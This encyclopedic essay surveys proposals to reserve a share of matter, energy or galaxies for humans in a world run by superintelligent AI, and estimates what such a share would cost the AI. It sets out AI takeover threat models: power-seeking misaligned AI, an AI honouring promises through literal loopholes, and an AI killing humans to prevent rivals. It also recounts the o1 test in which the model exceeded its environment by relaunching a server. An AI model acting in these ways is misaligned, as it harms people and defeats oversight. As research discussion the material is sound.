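# A guaranteed share of resources for humanity under superintelligent AI

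## Background: superintelligent AI, human survival and the resources at stake

A guaranteed share of resources for humanity is a part of all matter, energy or territory that a rule sets aside for humans in advance, whatever they contribute to the economy. Writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed such shares for a world in which AI systems run most of industry and government and go on to settle space. Such a world raises the questions of what humans could still keep and whether it would be enough. The proposals range from the Earth alone to a small percentage of everything AI systems could ever reach.

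A very small share of the Sun's energy could supply humanity with far more than it uses today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts human energy use at roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that sunlight is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. It is much less clear whether AI systems would leave humans even a very small share, and whether humans could keep it.

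### Superintelligence, misaligned AI and digital minds

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a society of them, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans by about 2035, and they expect physical industry to change quickly afterwards. Human labour now limits how fast factories can multiply. Robots that can build more robots, mines and power plants would remove that limit, and output might then double every few years or even months. They base this estimate on growth models and current factory construction times. If it is roughly right, planets and starlight could become usable resources within a few human generations.

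A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity want. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) sets out the usual argument for worrying about such systems. Some AI systems will choose actions because they promote a goal. Money, technology and political control help with almost any goal, and having more of them usually helps more, so these systems may seek a great deal of power. Nobody has a reliable method for giving an AI the goals its makers intend, so the result could be very powerful systems whose goals exclude human welfare. Bales considers this argument far from decisive and doubts that AI systems will seek power without limit.

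Humans could die in such a world even if no AI intended to harm them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes industrial expansion that boils the oceans or takes the biosphere apart for material. Whether people survive then depends on how much the AI would have to give up to keep them alive and how much it cares about doing so. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun would warm the planet by about 25 degrees Celsius through waste heat.

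Digital minds might have their own claims to resources. A digital mind, which may be an AI or a copy of a human mind, runs on computer hardware and so can be copied. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from the assumption that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, which is a philosophical position and not an established result. A human child takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up, whereas copying a finished digital mind requires only free hardware, so the population of digital minds could grow exponentially until it ran short of something else. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than humans and live on much less energy.

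### Why look for a minimal commitment?

Many people who expect superintelligence think of the outcome as all or nothing. As MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this view, either developers align AI and then use it to solve every other problem, or they fail and humanity permanently loses control. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view mainly because aligned AI would leave many problems unsolved. The idea of a guaranteed share suggests a different objection, that humans might not lose everything even if alignment fails.

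Developers with imperfect control over an AI's goals might fail to align it fully but still instil a minimal commitment to leave humans alive and in possession of some resources. This commitment is less demanding than full alignment, which would require the AI to act well across the whole range of things people value, many of which they cannot state precisely. Bales mentions this possibility in a footnote, alongside several other reasons for optimism, but does not argue for it.

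A training method that fails to instil a large set of values in an AI may also fail with a small one. A weak or distorted concern for humans could also be harmful. Redwood Research considers the possibility that AI systems acquire preferences about people during training, then alter those people without informed consent, to a degree that amounts to killing them. It judges this possible but unlikely to be a large factor. A useful commitment would therefore have to cover what happens to people as well as how much they own.

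An adequate share of resources, if the guarantee held, would prevent what Bales calls "incapacitation", the loss of people's power to get food and shelter, form social ties and build a good life. It could still leave entirely in place what Bales calls "disenfranchisement", humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. If that loss of influence never ended, it would be a case of permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but never again controls more than a small part of the future.

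### Energy and matter in the Solar System

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, use this figure in a study of whether a civilisation could afford to settle other galaxies. The Earth's part of it follows from geometry. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth it has spread over a sphere whose radius is the distance d between the two bodies, and the Earth, with radius R, blocks a flat disc of that sphere:

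fraction caught = πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, based on an Earth radius of 6,371 kilometres and a distance from the Sun of 149.6 million kilometres. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives rounded values of 2 × 10¹⁷ watts for the sunlight on Earth and 4 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun's total output, which yield 5 parts in ten billion.

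The Earth makes up about 0.0003% of the Solar System's mass, which is more than 6,000 times its share of the Sun's light. It weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, while the Sun, which holds nearly all the mass of the Solar System, weighs about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms.

One of the two figures measures a stock, the amount of matter that exists at a given moment, and the other measures a flow, the amount of sunlight that arrives every second. An owner can leave a tonne of iron on Mercury and use it next year, but sunlight that no solar panel captures is lost to the Solar System.

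Engineers could in principle use a planet's material to capture the Sun's energy. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a design that dismantles Mercury and turns half its mass into mirrors and other solar collectors orbiting the Sun, an arrangement known as a Dyson swarm. The work starts with one square kilometre of panels on the planet's surface. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the process speeds up, and in their model Mercury is fully dismantled after 31 years. The calculation assumes fully automated mining and manufacturing, which do not exist, but it indicates that known physics would let an advanced industry collect most of the Sun's light rather than only the small fraction that reaches Earth.

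Over the long run, matter holds far more energy than stars will release as light. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Matter falling into a black hole radiates 5.7% of its mass as light, though nobody knows whether a civilisation could build a power supply on that principle. A right to starlight alone might therefore cover only a minor part of the available energy.

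### The reachable universe

The Sun is one of about 250 billion stars in the Milky Way, by Armstrong and Sandberg's figure, and the Milky Way is a large galaxy among billions. The reachable universe consists of only the galaxies that probes leaving now could get to before cosmic expansion carries those galaxies out of range.

It is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its near neighbours together, but the gaps between more distant groups of galaxies keep growing, and a traveller has to cross space that stretches ahead of it. Cosmologists describe the stretching with a scale factor a(t), which equals 1 today. Measured on a map that expands along with space, the farthest that light leaving now can ever get is

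D = ∫ c dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future.

Ord explains that under the standard cosmological model, a(t) will eventually double every 12 billion years. From then on, light will cover half as much of the map in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. Because these distances keep halving, the total distance light can cover is finite. It comes to 16.5 billion light years, and the boundary at that distance is called the cosmic event horizon. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble telescope's deep-field images have already crossed it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), so we see them only by light they emitted long ago.

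The reachable universe is shrinking, so a later start means fewer galaxies within reach. Ord calculates that about three galaxies move out of reach every year. This is only around one part in five billion of the reachable volume, so a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies. A delay of a billion years would lose about a fifth. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach.

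The galaxies available to divide are those that can be reached. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that the fastest probes they considered could reach about 4 billion. They solved the equations of motion for probes that leave at a given speed and then coast, and multiplied the volume within range by an average density of galaxies. Ord estimates that light could reach about 20 billion galaxies.

| Source | Speed at departure | Greatest distance (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach |
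|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 762 million |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |
| Ord | light speed | 16.5 | about 20 billion |

The last two rows differ for two reasons, each accounting for roughly a factor of two. First, expansion gradually slows a coasting probe, so one launched at 99% of light speed falls well short of the distance light would reach, and volume grows with the cube of distance. Second, the rows use different definitions of a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies and estimate that the observable universe contains about 170 billion of them. *A Map of the Universe*, a survey of cosmic distances, gives the same number and defines bright as above a standard reference luminosity. Ord uses a higher density from a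 later estimate, which implies about 400 billion galaxies in the same region, and warns that there may be many more small, faint ones.

So 4 billion is a reasonable working estimate of the number of large galaxies that very fast probes could reach, though it could be several times too high or too low. All of these counts depend on the standard model of dark energy, the unexplained component of the universe that makes its expansion accelerate. Ord points out that if the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no fixed limit on the number of galaxies within reach.

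### Saturating and linear value

Whether a small share of all this is enough depends on how its owner values resources. If value is saturating, each extra unit soon adds almost nothing. For example, a family gains a lot from its first house, less from a second and very little from a hundredth. If value is linear, doubling the resources always doubles their value. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible values matter linearly if they can turn each extra tonne into the same number of lives.

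Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds that get much more well-being out of each unit of resources than humans do. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. An observer who simply adds up well-being values resources linearly, and so finds the split about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They suggest that an ordinary human might find the split more than 90% as good as owning everything, because the total would be so vast.

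The 90% figure is their illustration, and nobody has measured it. One simple model is V = r / (r + c), where V is the fraction of the greatest possible value that a share r delivers, and c is the share that delivers half of that value. If a 0.01% share delivers 90%, c must be about 0.001%. Doubling the human share to 0.02% would then raise its value only to about 95%.

Not everyone values resources this way. A person who wanted humanity to fill as many galaxies as possible would value galaxies linearly, so a 0.01% share would be worth 0.01% as much to them as the whole.

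## The proposals, and the unit in which a share is measured

### A 0.01% share as a compromise

Shulman and Bostrom present a 0.01% share for humans as a compromise between two sides that would each prefer to have everything. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to "super-beneficiaries", and policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A super-beneficiary is a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human does, and many digital minds might qualify just because they need so few resources to stay alive. In one of the paper's examples, the energy that supports a human for a month runs ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

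A simple utilitarian, who judges outcomes only by total well-being, would choose B. Shulman and Bostrom accept that on this view people ought to hand over everything and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful. Most humans would presumably choose A.

C does well by both standards because the utilitarian values resources linearly and most humans do not. The argument assumes that human wants saturate and that total resources will be enormous. Shulman and Bostrom expect this abundance because digital minds would make the economy many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

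Both sides then have a reason to settle before they know who will win. Suppose they agree that humans will get everything with probability p, and that otherwise digital minds will. On the paper's figures, humans can expect a value of p from the contest and at least 0.9 from the compromise, C. The utilitarian can expect about 1 − p from the contest, if A is worth close to nothing to the utilitarian, and 0.9999 from C. Both do better under C whenever p is between 0.01% and 90%. If an AI were already sure of winning, p would be below that range.

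Shulman and Bostrom also recommend C because it hedges against moral error and fairly reflects people's differing moral views. They add the condition that any policy both sides could accept should also limit the mass production of suffering, even if this leaves humans somewhat worse off.

How much a fixed share provides depends heavily on the wealth premise. If humans kept 0.01% of the energy they use today, each person would have about a quarter of a watt, while a resting human body needs 80 watts or more. If they had 0.01% of the Sun's output, each person would have more than 4 trillion watts, nearly a quarter of what all of humanity uses now. A share of the reachable universe would be larger still. Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that advanced technology could sustain a very large population there. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's later book, estimates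 at least 10⁵⁸ human lives run as software, so a 0.01% share could support 10⁵⁴. The figures for the Sun and the reachable universe assume technology that does not exist.

The total that the percentages refer to is less clear. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* restates the premise as a comparison between a world with vast numbers of digital minds and a much poorer world without them. If humans could have 100% only by never creating such minds, A would be 100% of the poorer world. Humans would then be richer under C than under A once digital minds increased total resources more than 10,000-fold.

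The saturation premise fails for people who care about rank. Shulman and Bostrom note elsewhere in the paper that pleasure from relative status or from power over others is inherently scarce. Someone who wants humanity to be the leading power in the universe would rate C poorly, however rich it made them.

Bostrom proposed a much smaller human share some years earlier. Haggstrom (2014) quotes a passage from Bostrom in which a superintelligence maximizes pleasure by converting the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure efficiently, and everyone dies. Bostrom suggests sparing a small preserve for humans, "say the Milky Way". The Milky Way is one of about 4 billion reachable galaxies, so this preserve is some 400,000 times smaller than a 0.01% share, and sparing it would barely reduce the total pleasure.

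### The Earth or the Solar System as a sanctuary

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a forum post, proposes walling off the Earth or the Solar System and reserving it for humans forever. It assumes that AI safety has succeeded and that humans will decide what happens to the universe. They might fill it with biological people much like those alive now, or with something stranger, such as digital people. The post argues that people cannot think clearly about this choice if one option means their own death, and that a firm promise of sanctuary to everyone now alive would remove that threat and make the decision less biased.

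According to the post, a great deal depends on that decision. If digital lives are worth as much as biological ones and need far fewer resources to run, a digital future could be thousands or millions of times better. The sanctuary, by comparison, would use one star system out of what the post says could be a septillion (10²⁴). That count is probably too high by a factor of a few thousand, but one star system would be a negligible share either way.

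### A galaxy without advanced AI, and a share for each person

The forum writer kh asks for much more in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*. AGI means artificial general intelligence, and "fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself. According to kh, anyone who starts this process should ensure that every living human can choose to move to a galaxy where AGI is banned forever, except for the AI that enforces the ban.

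The terms are fairly detailed:

- Nothing in the rest of the universe may affect the galaxy, and its inhabitants should probably be unable to see what happens elsewhere.
- People who move there wake up on a planet as much like the Earth before AGI as possible, with institutions that still work although many of the people who ran them are missing.
- No AI may manipulate the choice. Ideally the question would go to each person as they were before AGI existed.
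- Outsiders do not step in if the inhabitants waste their resources, become fascist or are about to kill themselves with engineered pathogens.

kh is open to variations. The ban could last 100 or 1,000 years instead of forever, which would avoid having to define "AI" for all time. A person could split into two copies, one of which moves while the other stays. The territory could also grow with the number of people who choose it.

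Alongside the galaxy, kh sets a minimum for each individual. Every living person should control at least

1 / (1,000 × the world population in 2025)

of all accessible resources. Added up over everyone, this comes to one part in a thousand, or 0.1%. kh reckons that there are around ten reachable galaxies per person, so each person would hold a hundredth of a galaxy and 100 people could pool their shares to get a whole one. With 4 billion galaxies and 8.2 billion people, there is only about half a galaxy per person, and it would take roughly 2,000 people to make up one galaxy.

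kh does not expect any of this to happen and puts the chance below 1%. The proposal is mainly a test for people who believe that self-improving AI would turn out well, because it makes them picture an AI keeping one precise promise over trillions of years. kh would rather ban AI and let humans slowly become more intelligent themselves.

Individual shares have drawn objections that don't apply to a common territory. One person who replied to kh feared that humanity would break up into a million or a billion separate galaxies. A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* pointed out that 0.1% of people could use their own resources to do something that 95% strongly opposed, such as torturing copies of a controversial politician. Another doubted that someone who believes the stars are fake could make sensible use of most of a galaxy.

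The largest share in this group, about half the universe's resources, comes from *Honorable AI*, which imagines offering a deal to an AI that keeps its word. For 1,000 years, the AI would destroy every other attempt to build AGI while affecting human life as little as possible. It would then divide the universe into two parts with roughly equal resources, take one in return for its services and leave the other to humans.

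### Taxed robot companies and human-only zones

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a human share of machine wealth. Fully automated companies would do the work and pay corporate taxes. Governments would pass the money on to everyone as a pension by gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Human voters would set the tax rate, and robots would have no vote. Moravec mentions an earlier plan by James Albus, an automation specialist in the US government, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries.

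In Moravec's proposal, humans also keep the Earth. Anyone who wants to become a robot, or to grow far beyond normal human limits, must give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on the planet. In return they receive enough money to set up a comfortable home in space.

The pension depends on companies that governments can tax, and Moravec saw two ways governments could lose them. Communities that charge too much will drive companies away. Research divisions in space will outlive parent firms that go bankrupt, and then nobody will tax or supervise them. Laws built into these machines will matter less and less as the machines redesign themselves. In a 1995 *Wired* interview recorded by Elon University, Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The article also describes such machines plundering all the local materials.

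In one scenario in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), the human share is land rather than a pension. Superintelligent AI systems own "machine zones" on Earth and respect private property. Humans, robots and hybrids share mixed zones, and some people live in human-only zones that ban enhanced bodies and any machine as intelligent as a human. These last zones exist because groups of people agreed early on that nobody there could sell property to non-humans.

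Tegmark doubts that the zones would last, even if the AI systems never stole anything. The AI systems could encourage political campaigns to lift the ban on land sales, and a parent might want to sell land to save a sick child. Low birth rates could also empty the zones within a few thousand years. The scenario doesn't fix how much land humans keep, so it lacks the guarantee that the later proposals try to provide.

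### The size of each share in stars

To compare the proposals on a common measure, the table assumes 4 billion reachable galaxies with an average of 100 billion stars each, fewer than the Milky Way has, for a total of 4 × 10²⁰ stars. A 0.01% share is 400,000 galaxies, or 4 × 10¹⁶ stars, while the Sun alone is one part in 4 × 10²⁰.

| Source | What humans would hold | Part of all reachable stars | Stars per living person |
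|---|---|---|---|
| *Honorable AI* | half the universe | 50% | 24 billion |
| *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* | the sum of the individual shares | 0.1% | 49 million |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 0.01% of resources | 0.01% | 4.9 million |
| Bostrom, quoted by Haggstrom | the Milky Way | 1 in 1.6 billion | 30 |
| *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* | one average galaxy, if everyone moved | 1 in 4 billion | 12 |
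| *Sanctuary for Humans* | the Solar System | 1 in 4 × 10²⁰ | one star for everyone |

If shares are measured by the number of stars, equal shares can differ greatly in what their owners can do with them. A bright young star counts the same as a dim old one, or as one whose planets someone has already taken away.

### Loopholes in each unit

Shulman and Bostrom write of "resources" and kh of "accessible resources", but neither proposal specifies a unit. An AI that kept to the exact words of such a promise might therefore hand over something worthless. Moravec expected a mild form of this problem. He thought robot companies with built-in laws would have no desire to cheat but might find "creative interpretations", and that people would need time to adjust the laws until they worked as intended. Nobody has tested such a promise on a superintelligence, so the loopholes below are inferred from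 physics and the wording alone.

**Mass.** A 0.01% share of the Solar System's mass is about 2 × 10²⁶ kilograms, or 33 Earths. Uranus and Neptune make up 95% of that amount, so an AI could meet the guarantee by giving humans those two cold planets and some gas, and keep the Earth for itself. If the share also covered mass beyond the Solar System, the AI could offer the thin gas between galaxies, which makes up much of the ordinary matter in the universe. At one atom per cubic metre, a kilogram of hydrogen fills a cube 840,000 kilometres on each side. The AI could also offer dark matter, which is even more plentiful but which nobody knows how to use. Better wording would promise the same fraction of every chemical element and every type of object, and would list the Earth separately.

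**Usable energy.** Using energy does not destroy it. A solar panel turns sunlight into electricity, the electricity does some work, and nearly all the energy ends up as heat. If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors inside the Earth's orbit and used all the power on the spot, the collectors would give off the Sun's full output as infrared radiation. The Earth would still receive its 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and might stay nearly as warm as now, but it would be dark and plants would die.

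A promise should therefore cover the work that energy can do. If a source has temperature T and its surroundings have temperature T₀, both in kelvin, the largest fraction of its heat that can become work is

1 − T₀ / T.

In surroundings at about 300 kelvin, where people live, up to 95% of the heat from a source as hot as the Sun's surface (5,800 kelvin) could in principle be converted to work, compared with only 3% of waste heat at 310 kelvin. A suitable guarantee would therefore specify a number of watts of work, delivered where people live from a stated date. It would also guarantee that the Earth keeps its sunlight as sunlight, rather than as energy in another form.

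**Volume.** A share of space measured by volume could contain almost nothing, because nearly all of space is empty. For example, 0.01% of the volume of a ball centred on the Sun and reaching Neptune's orbit is a smaller ball with a radius of 1.4 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An AI could place that smaller ball above the plane of the planets, where there is almost no matter. On a larger scale, it could offer the great voids between galaxies. A promise of space should specify what the space contains and the date of that inventory, or an AI could strip a galaxy before handing it over.

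**Computing capacity.** This unit would suit digital people best. The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* has prompted discussion of a human share that is not tied to any location but is a portion of the computing done throughout the reachable universe. An AI could keep such a promise and still provide processors that run only programs it chooses, or that have too little memory to be useful.

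The AI could also delay delivery. The least energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a given amount of energy can erase 100 times as many bits at 3 kelvin as at 300. An AI that owed humans 0.01% of all the operations it would ever perform could deliver them in the cold, distant future, long after everyone now alive had died. The wording would have to let humans choose the programs, set minimum memory and maximum signal delays, and require the supply to start early. People with bodies would also need the right to take matter and energy instead of computation.

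A **share of output** is the most familiar unit, because taxes and dividends already work this way, but it is also one of the easiest to evade. If AI systems make things for their own use and sell nothing, 0.01% of sales is zero. They could also pay in films or games, which cost almost nothing to copy, and value them at a high list price. Even if they paid the full share in money, it might buy little of what people need. In Tegmark's mixed zones, for example, machine-made goods are cheap but land is astronomically expensive.

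*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that goods and services are the wrong measure for a superintelligence, because it could produce them almost perfectly from whatever matter it had. In the long run, its only limits are matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. A share of output would be safer if humans took a fixed part of every tonne mined and every unit of usable energy collected, before anyone made or priced anything.

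Two general methods could help with any of these units. In one, the AI divides everything into 10,000 lots of its own design and humans choose one. This gives the AI a reason to make the lots equally good if humans can judge them, but it might be able to hide a defect that no human would find. Drawing the lot at random would be dangerous, because the AI could put everything of value into one lot and leave humans with a 99.99% chance of getting a worthless one.

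The other method is to take one star system in every 10,000 by a fair lottery. Out of 4 × 10²⁰ stars, a sample that large would closely match the whole, and nobody would have to judge its quality. But human property would be scattered across AI territory, and signals would take years or longer to travel between holdings.

### Fractional and territorial shares

Shulman and Bostrom propose a fractional share, which is a percentage of a total, while *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes a territorial share, which is a named place. The fractional share looks far larger in the table, but only because the figures there are based on the assumption that AI systems have already settled everything within reach.

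A fractional share could be disastrous in the early years. While AI systems control only the Earth, 0.01% of its surface is 51,000 square kilometres, about the size of Costa Rica. Fitting everyone into it would mean more than five times the population density of Manhattan. A 0.01% share of energy would exceed the sunlight that falls on the Earth only when the total energy captured passed 10,000 times that amount, or about 1/220,000 of the Sun's output. If AI systems captured all of the Sun's light, the human share would be around 220,000 times what the Earth receives.

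Humans can also check a territorial share more easily than a percentage. Anyone on Earth could see whether AI systems had entered the Solar System. To check a percentage, people need to know the total, which the AI could understate. For example, it could pass most of its galaxies to a successor and count only what it still owned. A safer promise would define the total as everything reachable on a given date, whoever owns it later.

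Distance makes the total even harder to check. Light leaving Earth now can reach places up to 16.5 billion light years away, but a signal that has to return can go only half as far, and half the radius encloses one-eighth of the volume. Settlers in the other seven-eighths could never get news or goods back to Earth, even at almost the speed of light. Humans would have to go and live in that region to benefit from its galaxies.

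An AI that chose which galaxies to give away could pick those at the edge of the reachable universe. At the present rate of loss, the outermost 0.01% of the reachable volume would be out of range in roughly 500,000 years. Even travellers who left in time would need well over 100 billion years to arrive, and by then every Sun-like star now shining there would have burned out. A promise of a fraction of the galaxies therefore needs to specify where they are or guarantee a fair mixture of near and far ones.

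Territory has its own weaknesses. *Sanctuary for Humans* would reserve the Solar System "forever", but the Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core in about 5 billion years and make the Earth too hot for oceans long before that. Owners of a single star would need permission to move elsewhere or bring in fuel.

A larger territory also helps less than its size suggests if its owners keep using more. Vinding's *The future of growth* cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would reach the Sun's entire output within 1,350 years and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. Billions of times more stars would allow only about 1,150 more years of growth. Even that estimate is too high, since nobody could cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in 2,500 years.

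A guarantee could combine the two forms. Humans might keep the Earth and its sunlight from the start, and also receive 0.01% of everything AI systems settle beyond it. Keeping the Earth would protect people while the total was small, and the percentage would give them a share of any later growth. For a utilitarian who counted every star, adding the Earth to a 0.01% share would increase the resources set aside for humans by less than one part in 10¹⁶.

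## What a human share would cost an AI, and whether it would pay

The Earth is a negligible part of what AI systems could come to own, so some people conclude that a superintelligence would leave it alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that losing little by sparing the Earth is not a reason to spare it.

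### Yudkowsky's sunlight argument

If AI systems surround the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth costs them about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of their income. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to Bernard Arnault, a billionaire with a fortune of $170 billion:

4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ × $170,000,000,000 ≈ $77.

Bernard Arnault would send you $77 only if the payment achieved something he wanted, however easily he could afford it. Similarly, an AI with no interest in anything on Earth wouldn't leave a gap in its solar collectors for sunlight to reach Earth, because doing so would leave it slightly worse off. Yudkowsky adds that random generosity wouldn't help much either, since Arnault could make only about 2.2 billion payments of $77 and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend the money on.

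Even if an AI wanted humans to live, the size of the Solar System would matter little, because keeping them alive takes far less energy than the Sun produces. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would be enough to power everyone's body. That is roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Humans could buy the sunlight instead only if they could produce more with it, by the AI's standards, than the AI could. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work did not always pay for their hay, and some went to glue factories. People who think humans could buy the sunlight often cite comparative advantage, the economic rule that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. In Yudkowsky's example of two countries that make hot dogs and buns, trade saves the efficient country one hour of work out of 26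 and the other country five hours out of 50. But the rule assumes that both countries go on existing, so it doesn't show that the stronger one gains more from trade than from taking the other's land.

The argument also requires at least one AI that wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because companies will keep training AI systems to solve harder problems. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a hacking test of OpenAI's 2024 model o1 in which the target server had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the server and made it print the answer. The test showed persistence within a task, which is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do with a star. More generally, Yudkowsky argues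 that even an AI with modest goals might build an ambitious successor to achieve them.

### Evidence that people pay for cheap preservation

Critics can accept all of this and still think AI systems might have some concern for humans. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued this in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay about what a completely indifferent AI would do. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100. People collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano thinks most people would also pay $100 to help aliens.

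This evidence comes from a single species, but it shows that intelligent beings can have many weak preferences that serve no larger plan. Christiano expects the preferences of AI systems to be similarly messy, and finds it hard to be confident that none of those preferences would favour human survival. One reason for optimism is that AI systems learn from human writing. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* thinks this makes it likely, though not certain, that later AI systems will value humans in the abstract.

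Nate Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as full alignment. The reason given in *Niceness is unnatural* is that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work, so a very different mind that filled in those details in its own way would probably end up with something humans wouldn't recognise as kindness. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he thinks it might then build an improved imitation of them, which he would not count as human survival.

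The disagreement is partly about what the AI would care about. *Being nicer than Clippy*, named after an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, distinguishes between preferring certain arrangements of matter and being reluctant to kill beings who already exist. Existing humans are unlikely to be anyone's ideal arrangement of matter, so only the reluctance would protect them. Yudkowsky thinks this reluctance is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures. No experiment has shown whether a superintelligence would have it.

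### The price of sunlight and waste heat

The $77 covers only the light that reaches the Earth. A working swarm of collectors would have to give up more light than that, because both the collectors and the Earth move. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, compares two designs for a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

In one design, collectors carry thrusters and move aside whenever they are about to block the Earth's light. The gap at any moment is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere around the Sun, but the thrusters and sensors add mass and construction time. In the other design, collectors stay out of the whole ring that this gap sweeps over a year. The ring is as wide as the Earth appears from the Sun. If R is again the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun,

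- momentary gap = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰
- ring = R / d ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

The ring is therefore 4d / R, or roughly 100,000 times, larger than the gap. On Arnault's scale it would cost about $7 million.

Even this figure is too low for a single layer of collectors at Mercury's distance, because it treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, so the light heading for the Earth fills a cone that narrows as it approaches. At Mercury's distance the cone is still about 860,000 kilometres across, and the ring would have to take up about 0.7% of the sphere. Arnault's bill would then be more than $1 billion. But most of the light passing through the ring would miss the Earth, and a second layer of collectors near the Earth's orbit could catch it, which would bring the loss back towards 4 × 10⁻⁵.

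Keeping the ring empty would also be difficult, because every orbit around the Sun either lies in the plane of the Earth's orbit or crosses it twice per circuit. Collectors on ordinary orbits would have to pass through the ring, although they could turn edge-on there and lose about the same amount of light. Drescher also points out that collectors would fail and drift, so the Earth's daylight would depend on maintenance for as long as the swarm existed.

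Waste heat from the swarm would add to the resources an AI needs to keep the Earth habitable. In the design Drescher discusses, about two-thirds of the captured sunlight becomes waste heat. If the collectors radiated it evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive this infrared as well as its normal sunlight, and a simple energy balance suggests that the planet would warm by more than 40 degrees Celsius. The AI would therefore have to direct the heat away from the Earth or shade the planet from it, in addition to leaving a clear view of the Sun.

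Industry on the Earth's surface is the other source of heat. Drescher calculates that extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would warm it by about 0.7 degrees. A cap at that level would still allow nearly 100 times humanity's present energy use, but it would stop AI systems from running a much larger industry here. They would lose little in the long run. Deuterium is the usual fuel proposed for fusion power, and Drescher estimates that fusing all of it in the oceans would release only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day. But the cap could matter a great deal early on, when the Earth has nearly all the factories.

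### The price of delay

For an AI that plans to settle other galaxies, the biggest drawback of sparing the Earth is probably the delay. Redwood Research guesses that keeping humans physically alive would delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. Christiano also guesses that it would be closer to a month than a year.

About one part in five billion of the reachable universe moves out of range every year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. If there are 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, that is nearly 7 billion stars, whereas the Earth gets its sunlight from only one.

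Redwood Research estimates that preserving the Earth itself, and not just its people, would probably take less than a billionth of all resources. An AI would lose about a billionth by delaying for five years. The estimate of how many galaxies a delay would lose rests on standard cosmology, but nobody has modelled in detail how long an AI would have to wait.

The AI would also give up the Earth's material. The Earth holds about half of the rock and metal in the four inner planets, so this could be a real sacrifice for an AI that could not yet mine the Sun or the giant planets. But the swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg designed needs only half of Mercury. Soares notes that an AI could burn the biosphere for fuel as well as capturing sunlight. He says, from memory, that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that area. If so, burning all of it would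 provide less energy than the Sun emits in a thousandth of a second, though it could slightly speed up the first stage of growth.

### The price of policing humans

An AI might also kill humans to stop them from building a rival. As Soares argues, people who have made one superintelligence could make another, and killing them seems easier than monitoring everyone forever.

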